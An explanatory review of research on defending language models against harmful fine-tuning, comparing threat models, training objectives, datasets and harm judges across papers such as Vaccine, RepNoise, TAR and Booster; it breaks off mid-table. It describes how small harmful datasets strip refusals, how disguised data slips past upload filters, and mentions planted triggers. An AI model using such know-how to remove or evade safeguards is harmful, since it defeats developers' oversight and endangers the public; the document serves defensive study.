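# Threat models and baselines in research on defenses against harmful fine-tuning

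## What harmful fine-tuning is and what a defense paper has to specify

Harmful fine-tuning is further training of a safety-trained language model that weakens its safeguards, whether or not the person who orders the training intends that. Researchers have proposed dozens of defenses against it since 2023. To choose among them, a developer has to know how each one was tested.

A large language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection that includes a good deal of harmful material. Developers then add safety training, also called safety alignment. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim of this training as a model that refuses every harmful prompt. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce safe answers to harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward the kinds of answers that people prefer. Neither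 method reliably deletes what the model learned before.

Fine-tuning for a customer works the same way, but on a smaller dataset and for a narrower purpose, such as sorting complaints. Full fine-tuning can change all the weights (the numbers that make up the model). Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA in place of W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Both methods push the model toward whatever the new data contain, and neither ordinarily protects the weights that produce refusals.

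### The findings of late 2023

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's paid service, and Meta's open model Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. They then gave each model 330 other harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of answers with the most harmful grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8% after fine-tuning on ten examples, which cost less than $0.20. For the Llama model, it rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after ten examples and 80.0% after a hundred.

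In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open models from five organizations on 100 examples. The models gave violating answers to between 0 and 25.5% of 200 held-out questions before the training and to at least 98% afterwards. The attack left the models about as capable as before. For instance, Llama-2-13B-Chat's average across six general benchmarks fell from 55.8 to 55.1.

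Harmless data sometimes weakened refusals too. When Qi and colleagues trained for one pass on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for the Llama model. This finding depends more on the data than the first one does. In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) could not efficiently break a model's safety training with harmless data on any of the three tasks they tried. The form of the task may matter, since Alpaca trains a model to comply with many kinds of requests, while a sentiment task trains it to print one label.

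### Two settings, three places to defend

In a fine-tuning service, the user uploads data, and the provider trains and hosts the model. The user controls the data but not the training settings. Papers on this case usually describe the uploaded data by its harmful ratio p, the share of examples that are harmful, with p = 0 for harmless data only. With an open-weight model, the user downloads the parameters and can train them in any way, and the publisher can no longer control what happens to them. Researchers disagree about which case defense research should focus on.

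Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, sort most defenses by when they act:

- An alignment-stage defense changes the safety training itself. Vaccine, for example, disturbs the model's internal activations during that training so that later shifts do less damage.
- A fine-tuning-stage defense changes the user's training run or data. SafeInstr, for example, mixes safety examples into the data.
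- A post-fine-tuning defense repairs the finished model. Antidote, for example, finds the weights most involved in harmful answers and sets them to zero.

A provider applies an alignment-stage defense once, but has to apply the other two kinds for every customer's request. The publisher of an open-weight model can use only defenses that it builds into the model before release.

### What a paper has to fix

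A defense's score means little unless the paper specifies eight things. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, warn that studies easily become incomparable when they use different assumptions and measures. The table lists all eight, with the choices Huang, Hu and Liu made for the main experiment in *Vaccine*.

| What a paper has to fix | Choice in the *Vaccine* experiment |
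|---|---|
| Attacker | A user of a fine-tuning service who controls only the data |
| Attack budget | 1,000 examples, 20 passes over them, one learning rate |
| Data | BeaverTails for safety training, attack and harm test; SST-2 for the user's task |
| Starting model | Llama-2-7B without Meta's own safety training |
| Judge | The moderation model released with BeaverTails |
| Utility test | Accuracy on 500 SST-2 test items |
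| Baselines | No safety training, ordinary safety training, and three methods that act during the user's training |
| Repeated runs | One figure per setting, with no measure of spread |

The attack budget covers the data, training steps, compute and number of attempts. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), an early attempt to define what a defense must achieve, recommends long attacks over a wide range of learning rates. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and the range should run from a rate too low to teach the model anything to one high enough to ruin it.

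The defender's harmful examples may be of the same kind as the attacker's, but the two sets must not overlap. If they do, the test shows only that the defense works against data the defender has already seen. In *Booster*, for instance, Huang and colleagues gave the defender 5,000 harmful examples from the same distribution as the attack data and kept the two sets separate.

In their survey, Huang and colleagues point out that when a defense starts from a model whose vendor has already done the safety training, it may work only because of some unknown step in the vendor's process. They suggest starting from an unaligned model for alignment-stage defenses, but concede that a ready-made aligned model is simpler for the other two kinds.

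### One standard experiment

The experiment in *Vaccine* has three steps. The researchers first train Llama-2-7B for safety with LoRA, making 50 passes over the safe answers in BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions with both safe and harmful answers.

They then simulate the user's fine-tuning by merging the first LoRA adapter into the model and training a second one on 1,000 examples. At p = 0.1, 100 of these are harmful examples from BeaverTails, and the other 900 come from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. They train for 20 passes in batches of five, for a total of 4,000 updates.

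Finally, they test the resulting model on 500 unseen BeaverTails prompts, and the judge flags the unsafe answers. The harmful score is the percentage flagged, so lower is better. Fine-tune accuracy is the percentage of 500 SST-2 test items that the model labels correctly. The table gives both as harmful score / accuracy.

| Model | p = 0 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 34.2 / 95.6 | 81.0 / 94.0 | 77.6 / 94.6 | 79.2 / 94.4 |
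| Ordinary safety training | 48.6 / 94.2 | 52.6 / 94.8 | 55.2 / 94.4 | 60.0 / 94.2 |
| EWC | 50.6 / 88.6 | 50.6 / 87.4 | 50.6 / 86.8 | 50.6 / 80.6 |
| Vaccine | 42.4 / 92.6 | 42.8 / 93.0 | 48.2 / 93.8 | 56.6 / 95.0 |

At p = 0.1, Vaccine lowers the harmful score from 55.2 to 48.2, or from 276 flagged answers to 241, and reduces accuracy by 0.6 points. This is a modest gain, if it holds up. With 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about three points (treating the two sets of answers as independent). The seven-point gap at p = 0.1 is a little over twice the standard error, and the 3.4-point gap at p = 0.2 is about equal to it. This standard error does not include variation between training runs.

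The level of the scores matters as much as the gap between them. The model with ordinary safety training already scores 48.6 after fine-tuning on harmless data, so adding 100 harmful examples raises its score by only 6.6 points. Qi and colleagues also used 100 harmful examples, and their Llama model went from 0.3% to 80.0%. But they trained on harmful examples alone, updated every weight, used a learning rate five times as high, started from Meta's safety-trained model and counted a response as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the worst grade. The two results don't contradict each other, but we can't tell from them which of these differences caused the larger increase.

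The settings can be hard to follow even within one paper. Huang and colleagues give p = 0.1 as their default, but their comparisons across models and tasks "under default setting" repeat the SST-2 figures from their runs at p = 0.05.

Even so, researchers still use this design. *Surgery* (2026), *Antibody* (2026) and *Safety Anchor* (2026) vary the harmful ratio and report both a harmful score and task accuracy. *Beyond Average Safety* (September 2026) calls the two measures "standard HFT [harmful fine-tuning] practice". *SLDR* (October 2026) keeps the mixture of harmful and task data but switches to Llama 3.1 and a different judge.

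### Resistance and stability

The two measures correspond to the two goals of a defense. Resistance means the model stays safe under attack. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* defines this using a threshold φ, the most harm the defender will accept, and a measure f of the model's harmfulness after t training steps. Under strong resistance, f never exceeds φ, however long the attacker trains. Under weak resistance, f eventually exceeds φ, but only after more steps than the attacker can run.

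Vaccine seems at best to delay the harm. At p = 0.05, its harmful score rises from 41.4 with 500 examples to 55.4 with 2,500, while the score for ordinary safety training rises from 49.6 to 61.4. Vaccine's score stays lower, but a user who uploads more data still gets a more harmful model.

Stability means that the model remains useful. A paper has to report it because a method may resist harmful fine-tuning by learning less overall. Much of the resistance of EWC (elastic weight consolidation), an older method that limits changes to weights that mattered in earlier training, seems to come from this. Its harmful score stays at 50.6 whatever the harmful ratio, but its accuracy at p = 0.2 is 80.6%, against 94.2% for ordinary safety training, and on a set of school mathematics problems it reaches 5.8% against 23.4%.

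A model can also get a low harmful score because it no longer works. When Huang and colleagues replaced Vaccine's calculated disturbances with strong random noise, the harmful score fell to 16.6, but accuracy fell to 46.6%, roughly chance level on a task with two possible answers. For this reason, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) marks every result in which a defense succeeded because the model collapsed, whatever the harmful score.

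The meaning of "stability" has shifted. In the *Immunization* framework, it means the model's general ability before any user trains it, and a separate, optional condition called trainability covers how well the model can still learn harmless tasks. The survey by Huang and colleagues uses "stability" for performance on the user's task after fine-tuning, which is closer to trainability. A defense could pass one test and fail the other, because fine-tune accuracy on SST-2, for example, doesn't measure whether the model has become worse at mathematics.

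### Comparable tests and sound tests

Readers can easily confuse whether these papers use the same setup, which would let them compare the papers' numbers, with whether each paper's setup supports that paper's claim.

Results that are easy to compare across papers do not necessarily support claims about every attacker, as the learning rate shows. In the survey, Huang and colleagues explain that they chose a low rate for the user's training partly because it does not raise the harmful score much, while the model still learns the task. A service provider controls that setting and might well choose a low rate for the same reason. If ten papers used the same rate, their results would be easier to compare and could support claims about such a provider, but would not show what happens when someone downloads the weights and trains at a higher rate. Conversely, another team might test an open-weight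 defense across a wide range of rates, but with data and a judge that nobody else uses. Its claim could be sound, but readers could not tell whether the defense works better than Vaccine.

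## What the papers assume about the attacker and the defender

Papers on defenses differ in which attacker they assume and in what they assume the defender has in advance. Many also include an assumed attack in the objective used to train the defended model.

### Who controls what

Huang and colleagues' survey describes what the attacker and the defender control in five settings. The table shows the two settings in which the attacker is a user who fine-tunes the model. It adds control of the data, which the survey covers in its text.

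| | Fine-tuning service | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Provider | Publisher |
| Fine-tuning data | User, but the provider can filter or change them | User |
| Training method and settings | Provider | User |
| Deployment | Provider | User |
| Inference (running the finished model) | User | User |

In the remaining three settings, the attacker either only writes prompts or is the model's publisher, who has hidden a trigger in the model that switches off its safeguards.

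The survey isn't quite consistent about who controls what in a fine-tuning service. Its table gives the user and the provider partial control of fine-tuning, while its text gives the provider full control of the training method and settings. Both can be true if "fine-tuning" in the table includes the data. The table also gives the provider no control of inference, which is harder to accept because a provider that hosts a model can screen prompts and answers, as the survey mentions elsewhere. A defense that lets some harm through in a paper's test might be good enough in a service that also screens answers.

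Users of a fine-tuning service may upload harmful examples by accident, because they didn't or couldn't check their data. Huang and colleagues think this is more common than a deliberate attack. An attacker may disguise the examples, or try different ones if the model still refuses, but these users have no reason to do either. A test with one fixed dataset is therefore better evidence about accidents than about attacks.

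Some papers compare defenses across the two settings. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) assume that the defender loses all control once the attacker has the weights. One of the methods they compare with their own, RepNoise, is Security Vectors, which works only if the defender controls the attacker's training run. After their weakest attack, the two methods had almost the same average harm score (0.07 for Security Vectors and 0.08 for RepNoise). After the strongest, the scores were 0.66 and 0.12. Rosati and colleagues point out that the methods need different kinds of control, but someone who reads only the results table could take them for alternatives.

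Li and colleagues instead group attackers by their access. An attacker may be able to add examples to the training data, change the weights directly, upload data to a fine-tuning service, or publish a tampered LoRA adapter for others to download. The survey's table has no row for attackers who publish tampered adapters. Li and colleagues find that studies differ widely in what they assume attackers and defenders can do.

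### Which attacks the defenses have faced

Huang and colleagues also noted what kind of fine-tuning data each of 31 defenses faced in its own paper. The table below counts their entries in the April 2026 version of the survey. "Harmful data" includes mixtures of harmful and harmless examples.

| When the defense acts | Harmless data only | Harmful data only | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During safety training | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
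| During the user's fine-tuning | 7 | 6 | 3 | 16 |
| After the user's fine-tuning | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| All | 10 | 11 | 10 | 31 |

By this count, 21 of the 31 defenses were tested against only harmful or only harmless data, although the survey's threat model covers every harmful ratio from p = 0 upward. Huang and colleagues decline to say which defenses work best against which attacks. They write that too few papers cover both kinds of data, and that even papers testing the same kind use different datasets. Instead, they guess from how the methods work, expecting, for example, that a method that filters out harmful examples will help more against harmful data than against harmless data.

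The count needs some corrections. The survey supports each entry with one short passage from the paper, and for RepNoise that passage comes from the definition of the attack, not from the experiments. Rosati and colleagues did test harmless data, by fine-tuning the defended model on five harmless text-generation tasks and repeating the harmless-data experiment by Qi and colleagues. The entry for TAR has the same problem. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) built TAR, presented in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model. They trained two defended models on economics texts and checked whether the hazardous knowledge came back. It mostly did not. Accuracy on hazardous biology questions went from 28.1% to 30.1%, where guessing gives 25%.

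With both entries moved, the totals are 10 for harmless data only, 9 for harmful data only and 12 for both. Two of the 31 methods, LDIFS and LT/NG, are for image models. Without them, the totals are 9, 8 and 12.

The count is also less current than its date suggests. Apart from one method from August 2025, every defense in it was available by October 2024. The survey's longer list includes eight defenses that the count omits. Seven of these, including CTRAP and Surgery, are from 2025 or 2026.

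Huang and colleagues chose 14 early papers by searching Google Scholar for phrases such as "harmful fine-tuning" and "tampering attack". They then looked for newer papers that cited these, and checked reference lists for any they had missed. One author did the searching and the first sorting, which they acknowledge may have introduced bias. This method could miss researchers who work on the same problem under another name. For instance, some write about "unlearning", the removal of particular knowledge from a model, and ask whether further training brings the knowledge back.

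Only one of the 31 defenses, CIFR, was tested against harmful data disguised to pass a filter. This is a serious gap for fine-tuning services. According to the survey, OpenAI, Google and other large providers began to filter uploaded data after the first attacks became public, so hostile users now have a reason to disguise harmful examples. The survey lists at least four such attacks, the earliest from June 2024.

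Even plain harmful data can get past a filter. Huang and colleagues found that the moderation model released with BeaverTails missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. In an upload of 1,000 examples with p = 0.1, it would let through about eight of the 100 harmful examples and remove about 33 of the 900 harmless ones. Qi and colleagues needed only ten harmful examples to undo most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, though they didn't mix these with hundreds of harmless ones.

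### The attack inside the training formula

A developer has to finish an alignment-stage defense before any attacker appears, so the method must include some guess about what the attacker will do. In several papers, this guess is a term in the objective that training minimizes.

Most of these objectives use two losses, each of which is low when the model is likely to give the answers in a dataset. Let w be the model's weights, f(w) the loss on harmful questions paired with safe answers, and h(w) the loss on harmful questions paired with harmful answers. A safe model has a low f and a high h. The gradient ∇h(w) points in the direction in which h rises fastest, and harmful fine-tuning moves the weights in the opposite direction.

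Vaccine's objective doesn't use h at all:

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of f(w, ε) ]

Here ε is a disturbance added to the model's hidden states, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, and ρ limits its total size across all layers. At each step, the method finds the disturbance that makes the safe answers least likely, then adjusts the weights so that the model still gives those answers.

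Huang and colleagues chose this objective because they saw hidden states drift during harmful fine-tuning, and drift further when the data contained more harmful examples. If fine-tuning adds ΔW to a weight matrix W, the output for an input x changes from Wx to Wx + ΔWx, and ε represents the extra term ΔWx. They find the worst ε with little computation by treating the loss as linear near the current hidden states, which makes the objective approximately f plus ρ times the size of the gradient of f with respect to those states. Vaccine therefore makes the safety loss less sensitive to small shifts in the hidden states.

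The formula does not include the attacker's data, learning rate or number of steps. The defender fixes ρ during safety training, but nothing keeps the later drift ΔW within that limit. A longer training run or a higher learning rate can push the drift past ρ.

RepNoise adds harmful examples. With s(w) as the loss on harmless examples, its objective is:

min over w of [ s(w) − β h(w) + α g(w) ]

Because of the minus sign, training raises the loss on harmful answers. The last term, g(w), measures how far the hidden states for harmful text are from random noise, so a low g means they carry little usable information. α and β set the weight of each term. The noise term seems to matter a lot. After the strongest attack in the main experiment by Rosati and colleagues, a model trained without it had an average harm score of 0.77, slightly above the undefended model's 0.73, while RepNoise scored 0.12.

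This objective also has no term for the attacker's training run. To address this, Rosati and colleagues argue theoretically that the less information the hidden states carry about harmful text, the less likely training is to reach harmful weights in a given time. But they derive this from a simplified approximation, and they report that attackers can still defeat the method with higher learning rates and more data.

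TAR simulates the attack itself. During safety training, Tamirisa and colleagues repeatedly make a copy of the model, attack it for 64 steps, and use the result to adjust the original:

min over w of [ λ₁ · (average of L(attack(w)) over simulated attacks) + λ₂ · R(w) ]

attack(w) means the weights after a simulated attack. When the aim is to suppress hazardous knowledge, L is low if the attacked model spreads its next-word predictions evenly over the whole vocabulary, so that they are still no better than random guesses. R protects general ability by combining the loss on harmless text with a penalty for hidden states that move away from those of the starting model.

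The choice of L made a large difference. When the researchers simply tried to raise the attacker's loss, it shot up for the first few simulated steps but stayed low for the later ones. The even-prediction version eventually kept the loss high along the whole simulated path. Calculating exactly how the attack's endpoint depends on the starting weights would take too much computation, so the researchers computed the gradient at the attacked weights and applied it to the original ones.

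The tests used up to 26 attacks, each 500 steps long by default. The defended model then answered 35.2% of the hazardous biology questions correctly on average, against 70.5% for the undefended model, so the resistance lasted well beyond the 64 simulated steps. But it depended on which attacks the simulation included. When Tamirisa and colleagues left out one two-phase attack, longer versions of that attack raised accuracy to 58.7%, compared with 29.7% when they included it. They take this as a sign that developers can patch weaknesses, but it equally suggests that the defender has to think of the attack first. Resistance also varied against parameter-efficient methods, such as LoRA, and against some learning rates outside the simulated range.

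Booster simulates a single step:

min over w of [ f(w) + λ ( h(w) − h(w − α ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖) ) ]

The term in the large parentheses is how much one harmful training step would reduce the harmful loss. Dividing the gradient by its length gives every simulated step the same length, α. Huang and colleagues describe TAR as designed to keep the harmful loss high after an attack, and Booster as designed to limit how much that loss falls.

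For a small α, that fall is approximately α‖∇h(w)‖, so Booster roughly flattens the harmful loss around the released weights. The formula doesn't limit how steep the loss becomes further away. In the standard experiment from *Vaccine*, the user's training makes 4,000 updates. Most of its examples are harmless, so even the first update will usually point in a different direction from the simulated one.

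Some defenses let harmful training succeed and try to make the result useless. CTRAP's objective is:

min over w of [ f(w) + λ C(w − α ∇h(w)) ]

C is the loss on nonsense answers to ordinary questions, such as answering a simple sum with "error error". A low C after the simulated step means the attacked model answers everything with nonsense.

The formula doesn't specify how much harmful data should trigger the collapse. That may not matter much to the publisher of an open-weight model, because a ruined model is no use to an attacker. In a fine-tuning service, a customer who accidentally uploaded a few harmful examples could pay for a broken model. That collapse would count as a failure of stability in the survey's sense.

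SEAM has the same aim but simulates no attack. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *One Step to the Side*, who sort fifteen defenses into those that stall harmful training and those that let it ruin the model, describe SEAM's objective in a general form:

min over w of [ f(w) + c(w) + K(w) ]

Here c(w) is the loss on harmless tasks, and K rewards weights at which the gradients of h and c point in opposite directions. A small harmful step of size η changes c by about −η ∇c·∇h. If the gradients oppose each other, c rises, so the model gets worse at harmless tasks as it becomes more harmful. But this holds only near the weights where the defender arranged the gradients, and only if the attacker trains on harmful data alone.

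### What the defender already has

The objectives also require different data. The table lists what the defender needs for each one.

| Defense | Data the defender needs |
|---|---|
| Vaccine | Harmful questions with safe answers |
| RepNoise | Harmful questions with both safe and harmful answers |
| TAR, for hazardous knowledge | Texts on the hazardous subject, and harmless texts |
| Booster | Harmful questions with safe answers, and others with harmful answers |
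| CTRAP | The same as Booster, plus ordinary questions with nonsense answers |
| SEAM | Harmful and harmless examples, as well as safe answers |

Vaccine assumes the defender has the least to work with. It stresses that the provider knows nothing about the user's data, and its method uses no harmful answers. However, all the harmful questions in its main experiment come from BeaverTails, so the defender has at least prepared for the kind of question the attacker uses.

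The rule that the defender's and the attacker's examples must not overlap is weak for methods that use harmful answers, as RepNoise shows. Rosati and colleagues trained the defense without one of five categories of harm, such as violent content or privacy violations, and then attacked the model with examples from the missing category. At the highest learning rate, the defended model scored between 0.00 and 0.14, while the undefended model scored between 0.74 and 0.80. But all these examples came from BeaverTails. The defense could fail when the attack used a different collection of harmful questions, and it didn't carry over from harmful questions to toxic text. Rosati and colleagues conclude that defenders are unlikely to have data that overlap so much with the attacker's, and that this limits the method.

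Tamirisa and colleagues gave their defender much more text, with about 62,000 passages for biology alone and a private collection for chemistry. For some of the attacks, they used a separate biology collection that the defender had never seen. This is a better test of an unknown attacker than a random split of one dataset, although the defender still knew the subject. Assuming that the defender knows the subject may be fair for a publisher worried about a few well-defined kinds of knowledge. It is less fair for refusals in general, since the publisher can't list every harmful request that someone might want answered.

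### The dispute over open-weight models

In their survey, Huang and colleagues doubt that open-weight models are the right case to study. They ask why anyone would attack their own copy of a model. If users damage its safeguards by accident, they trained and deployed it themselves, and the publisher isn't clearly responsible for what it then produces. The researchers suggest that an attacker might want to blame the publisher for weak safeguards. But they argue that the attacker could instead take another model that already lacks safeguards and claim that it came from the publisher's release, which no defense could prevent.

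Their remaining objection is that, in practice, a user with full control can train for longer. They are pessimistic about stopping this because the model has already learned from a huge amount of harmful text.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* assumes a simpler motive. The attacker wants help with something harmful or illegal, such as a phishing campaign, and the safety-trained model refuses. On this view, a model is unsafe if users can easily remove its safeguards, even if it behaves well with them in place. Rosati and colleagues add that attackers may steal weights that the developer never meant to release. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for safeguards that users may try to remove, also treats open weights as the central case.

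Tamirisa and colleagues also argue that developers have a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, so a developer whose model is easy to turn to harmful uses could be liable. This contradicts the survey's view of who is responsible, and neither paper settles the question.

The survey's point about motive seems weak, because someone who wants harmful help has an obvious reason to fine-tune a private copy. Its point about models without safeguards is stronger, although it concerns capability more than blame. If an equally capable model without safeguards is freely available, defending a new model prevents very little harm. The case for open-weight defenses is therefore strongest for models with harmful capabilities that no unprotected model has.

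Whether the defense is possible depends on how much training it has to withstand. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers who would use a significant fraction of the computing power that the original training took, since they could train their own model. They give 500 steps as an example of a reasonable limit. That is far less than a significant fraction of the original training, and an attacker who falls between the two fits their threat model but not most of their tests. In their 1,000-step runs, the result varied with the order of the training data. Other researchers later re-tested TAR and RepNoise and found both much less durable in some settings.

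A defense that stopped every open-weight attacker would also protect a fine-tuning service, where users can do less. Methods that filter uploads or change the training run wouldn't stop an open-weight attacker. A provider may still reasonably prefer a method that works only under its own settings if it does less damage to the customer's task, so the open-weight case isn't the right test for everyone. TAR, an open-weight defense, lowered accuracy on the retained general-knowledge questions by 10.6 percentage points on average.

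### The immunization conditions

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, an earlier paper from the RepNoise group, tries to define what a defense must achieve. It assumes an attacker who has enough harmful data and a limited budget of training steps, but can't train a large model from scratch. The framework covers both people who hold the weights and people who pay for a fine-tuning service. A defended model counts as immunized if it shows resistance (harm stays below a threshold φ), stability (it keeps its general ability) and generalization. Trainability on harmless tasks is a fourth, optional condition.

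Generalization means that the defense also works against harmful examples that the defender didn't have. In the weaker form, in-domain generalization, these are new examples of the same kind of harm, while the stronger form, cross-domain generalization, covers different kinds, as when the defender trained on toxic text and the attacker uses harmful questions. Trainability is on the list partly because users with harmless purposes would also want to remove a defense that stopped them from adapting the model at all.

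The framework gives two ways to set the harmfulness threshold φ. The strict threshold is the harmfulness of the safety-trained model before any attack. The looser one requires only that the defended model end up less harmful than the undefended model after a successful attack. Under the framework, meeting the looser threshold is an acceptable research goal for difficult datasets but does not count as an actual defense.

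RepNoise easily meets the looser of the two thresholds but narrowly misses the strict one after all six attacks in the main test by Rosati and colleagues. The safety-trained model had a harm score of 0.05 before any attack. After the attacks, which varied in strength, RepNoise scored between 0.08 and 0.13, and the undefended model between 0.47 and 0.74. RepNoise does well on the two conditions that concern usefulness. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 0.46 to 0.45, and after training on a harmless text-generation task it matched the original model's score of 0.83. It meets the generalization condition only within BeaverTails.

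The field adopted only part of this standard. Huang and colleagues credit the framework for their two goals, resistance and stability, but don't make generalization or trainability separate conditions. Tamirisa and colleagues instead define a safeguard as tamper-resistant if the model remains safe after a broad range of strong attacks. They set no threshold for "safe" and limit the attacker's computing power without fixing a number of steps.

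More than two years after the framework appeared, Li and colleagues found that researchers still had no fully consistent definition of a fine-tuning attack. Some papers use the term for planting a hidden trigger, so that the model misbehaves only when the trigger appears in a prompt. Others use it for a general weakening of refusals, with no trigger. Li and colleagues also count it as a safety failure when a model starts to refuse harmless requests, which a harmful score can't detect. Defenses differ in the same way, with some meant to find and remove a trigger and others meant to preserve the model's refusals as its weights change.

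## Which datasets, models and harm measures the papers use

Huang and colleagues' survey lists 38 defenses, with the harmful dataset and the kind of starting model each paper used. Sixteen of the 38 use BeaverTails, and no other harmful dataset appears in more than three entries. Twenty start from a model that its developer already trained for safety, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat. Seventeen start from a model without that training, and in most of these cases the researchers then did the safety training themselves. The remaining entry, for the image-model method LDIFS, is blank.

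*Surgery* should not be among the 17, because it starts from instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen, which their developers had already trained to follow requests and refuse harmful ones. The table lists it in the other group, so the totals become 21 and 16.

| When the defense acts | Defenses | Use BeaverTails | Start from a safety-trained model | Start from a model without safety training |
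|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| During safety training | 11 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| During the user's fine-tuning | 17 | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| After the user's fine-tuning | 9 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| All | 38 | 16 | 21 | 16 |

The choice of dataset and the choice of model tend to go together. Of the 16 defenses that start from a model without the developer's safety training, 11 use BeaverTails, compared with five of the other 21. Comparing defenses across the two groups therefore usually means comparing results on different datasets as well as different kinds of model.

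The survey's column for harmful data also includes some harmless data. Five entries are versions of Alpaca, and the entry for RSN-Tune is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. According to the survey, only one of these six papers, on SPPFT, also tested harmful fine-tuning data. The other five tested only harmless data, so their results provide little evidence about an upload full of harmful examples.

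### How the starting model changes the result

According to the survey, when papers test a defense on a ready-made safety-trained model, some unknown step in the developer's training may be responsible for part of the result. Suppose a defense mixes some refusals into a customer's data, and the chat model stays safe. The refusals may have taught the model something new, or they may only have brought back behavior it learned in the developer's much longer training. In the second case, the method could fail on a model with less safety training. A comparison with an undefended copy of the same chat model shows how much the defense adds to that model, but not which explanation is right.

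Models can also respond very differently to the same safety training. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) presents T-Vaccine, a version of Vaccine that disturbs only a few layers at a time, mostly those that react most strongly to harmful data. The researchers gave four models the same kind of safety training using 2,000 safe answers, then fine-tuned each on 900 examples from SST-2 and 100 harmful ones. The table shows their harmful scores.

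| Starting model | No safety training | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | T-Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 81.8 | 68.3 | 34.1 | 25.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 79.8 | 30.9 | 23.8 | 15.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 77.1 | 11.6 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 53.3 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

Compared with ordinary safety training, T-Vaccine lowers the score by 43 points on Gemma-2-2B but by only 0.2 points on Qwen2-7B, where the score was already close to zero. Tests on Qwen2-7B alone could have suggested that no defense is needed. Qwen2-7B also had the lowest score without any added safety training, perhaps because its pretraining data already contained refusals. If so, even a supposedly untouched model can already have had some safety training.

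Researchers who do the safety training themselves must choose the safe answers, and this choice can matter more than the defense. *Pharmacist* (2025) proposes a way to select the most useful safety examples. As a control, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on two complete sets of safe answers, then attacked both models with 100 harmful examples mixed with 900 from GSM8K. The model trained on 11,604 safe answers from BeaverTails scored 62.5, while the one trained on 5,018 from RepNoise-Refusal, a set that Rosati and colleagues derived from BeaverTails, scored 19.1. The gap was even wider when the user's data contained nothing harmful, with scores of 57.5 and 2.3.

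This probably explains an odd result in the original *Vaccine* experiment, where the model with ordinary safety training already scored 48.6 after harmless fine-tuning. *Vaccine* used the safe answers from BeaverTails itself. *Booster* used the data from Rosati and colleagues, and the corresponding score was 1.3.

### Five ways to score harm

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, looked at four defenses and three common harm measures, and found no measure that two of the defenses shared. The Vaccine paper used BeaverTails. The paper on LAT, which trains a model to withstand disturbances of its internal activations, used StrongREJECT and a GPT-4 judge. The papers on TAR and RR, a method that disrupts the activations behind harmful answers, used none of the three. Across the wider field, five kinds of score are common:

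- A moderation model labels each answer harmful or harmless, and the score is the percentage of harmful labels. Most papers in the Vaccine and Booster line use the model released with BeaverTails.
- GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 5. A paper can report the average grade or, like Qi and colleagues, the share of answers with the worst grade.
- Word matching searches for typical refusal phrases, such as "I cannot", and usually counts an answer without one as harmful. The researchers behind VLGuard, a defense for models that also process images, used word matching.
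- StrongREJECT gives each answer a score from 0 to 1, depending on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer is.
- WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects such as biology, and the score is the percentage of correct answers.

WMDP measures a model's knowledge, while the other four measure whether it complies with harmful requests. A model may refuse every dangerous request and still pick the right answers on WMDP, or comply with every request but lack the knowledge to score above chance. WMDP therefore suits TAR's test of hazardous knowledge, but it can't show whether a model would refuse to write a phishing email.

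Cost partly explains the choice among the other four. The BeaverTails moderation model is free. In their survey, Huang and colleagues consider GPT-4 accurate and less likely to draw objections from reviewers, but too expensive for many research groups.

The moderation model also makes mistakes, and it's hard to correct a published score for them because the error rates the survey measured on fine-tuning data may not hold for answers. At those rates, a model that never gave a harmful answer would score about 3.6, and one that gave only harmful answers would score about 92.3. Booster scored 1.6 on Qwen2-7B, so the moderation model must raise fewer false alarms on that model's answers than it did on the fine-tuning data.

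Judges can disagree about which of two defenses is better. Suppose researchers attack two models, one protected by defense A and the other by defense B, and collect 100 answers to harmful requests from each. The model with defense A refuses 70 times and complies 30 times with answers too vague to help anyone. The model with defense B refuses 40 times, produces nonsense 40 times and gives 20 detailed harmful answers. If the moderation model flags every answer that complies and nothing else, it flags 30 answers for A and 20 for B, so B looks better. If a graded judge gives 0.2 to a vague answer, 0.9 to a detailed one and 0 to the rest, the average harm score is 0.06 for A and 0.18 for B, so A looks better.

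| Judge (invented figures) | Defense A | Defense B | Better defense |
|---|---|---|---|
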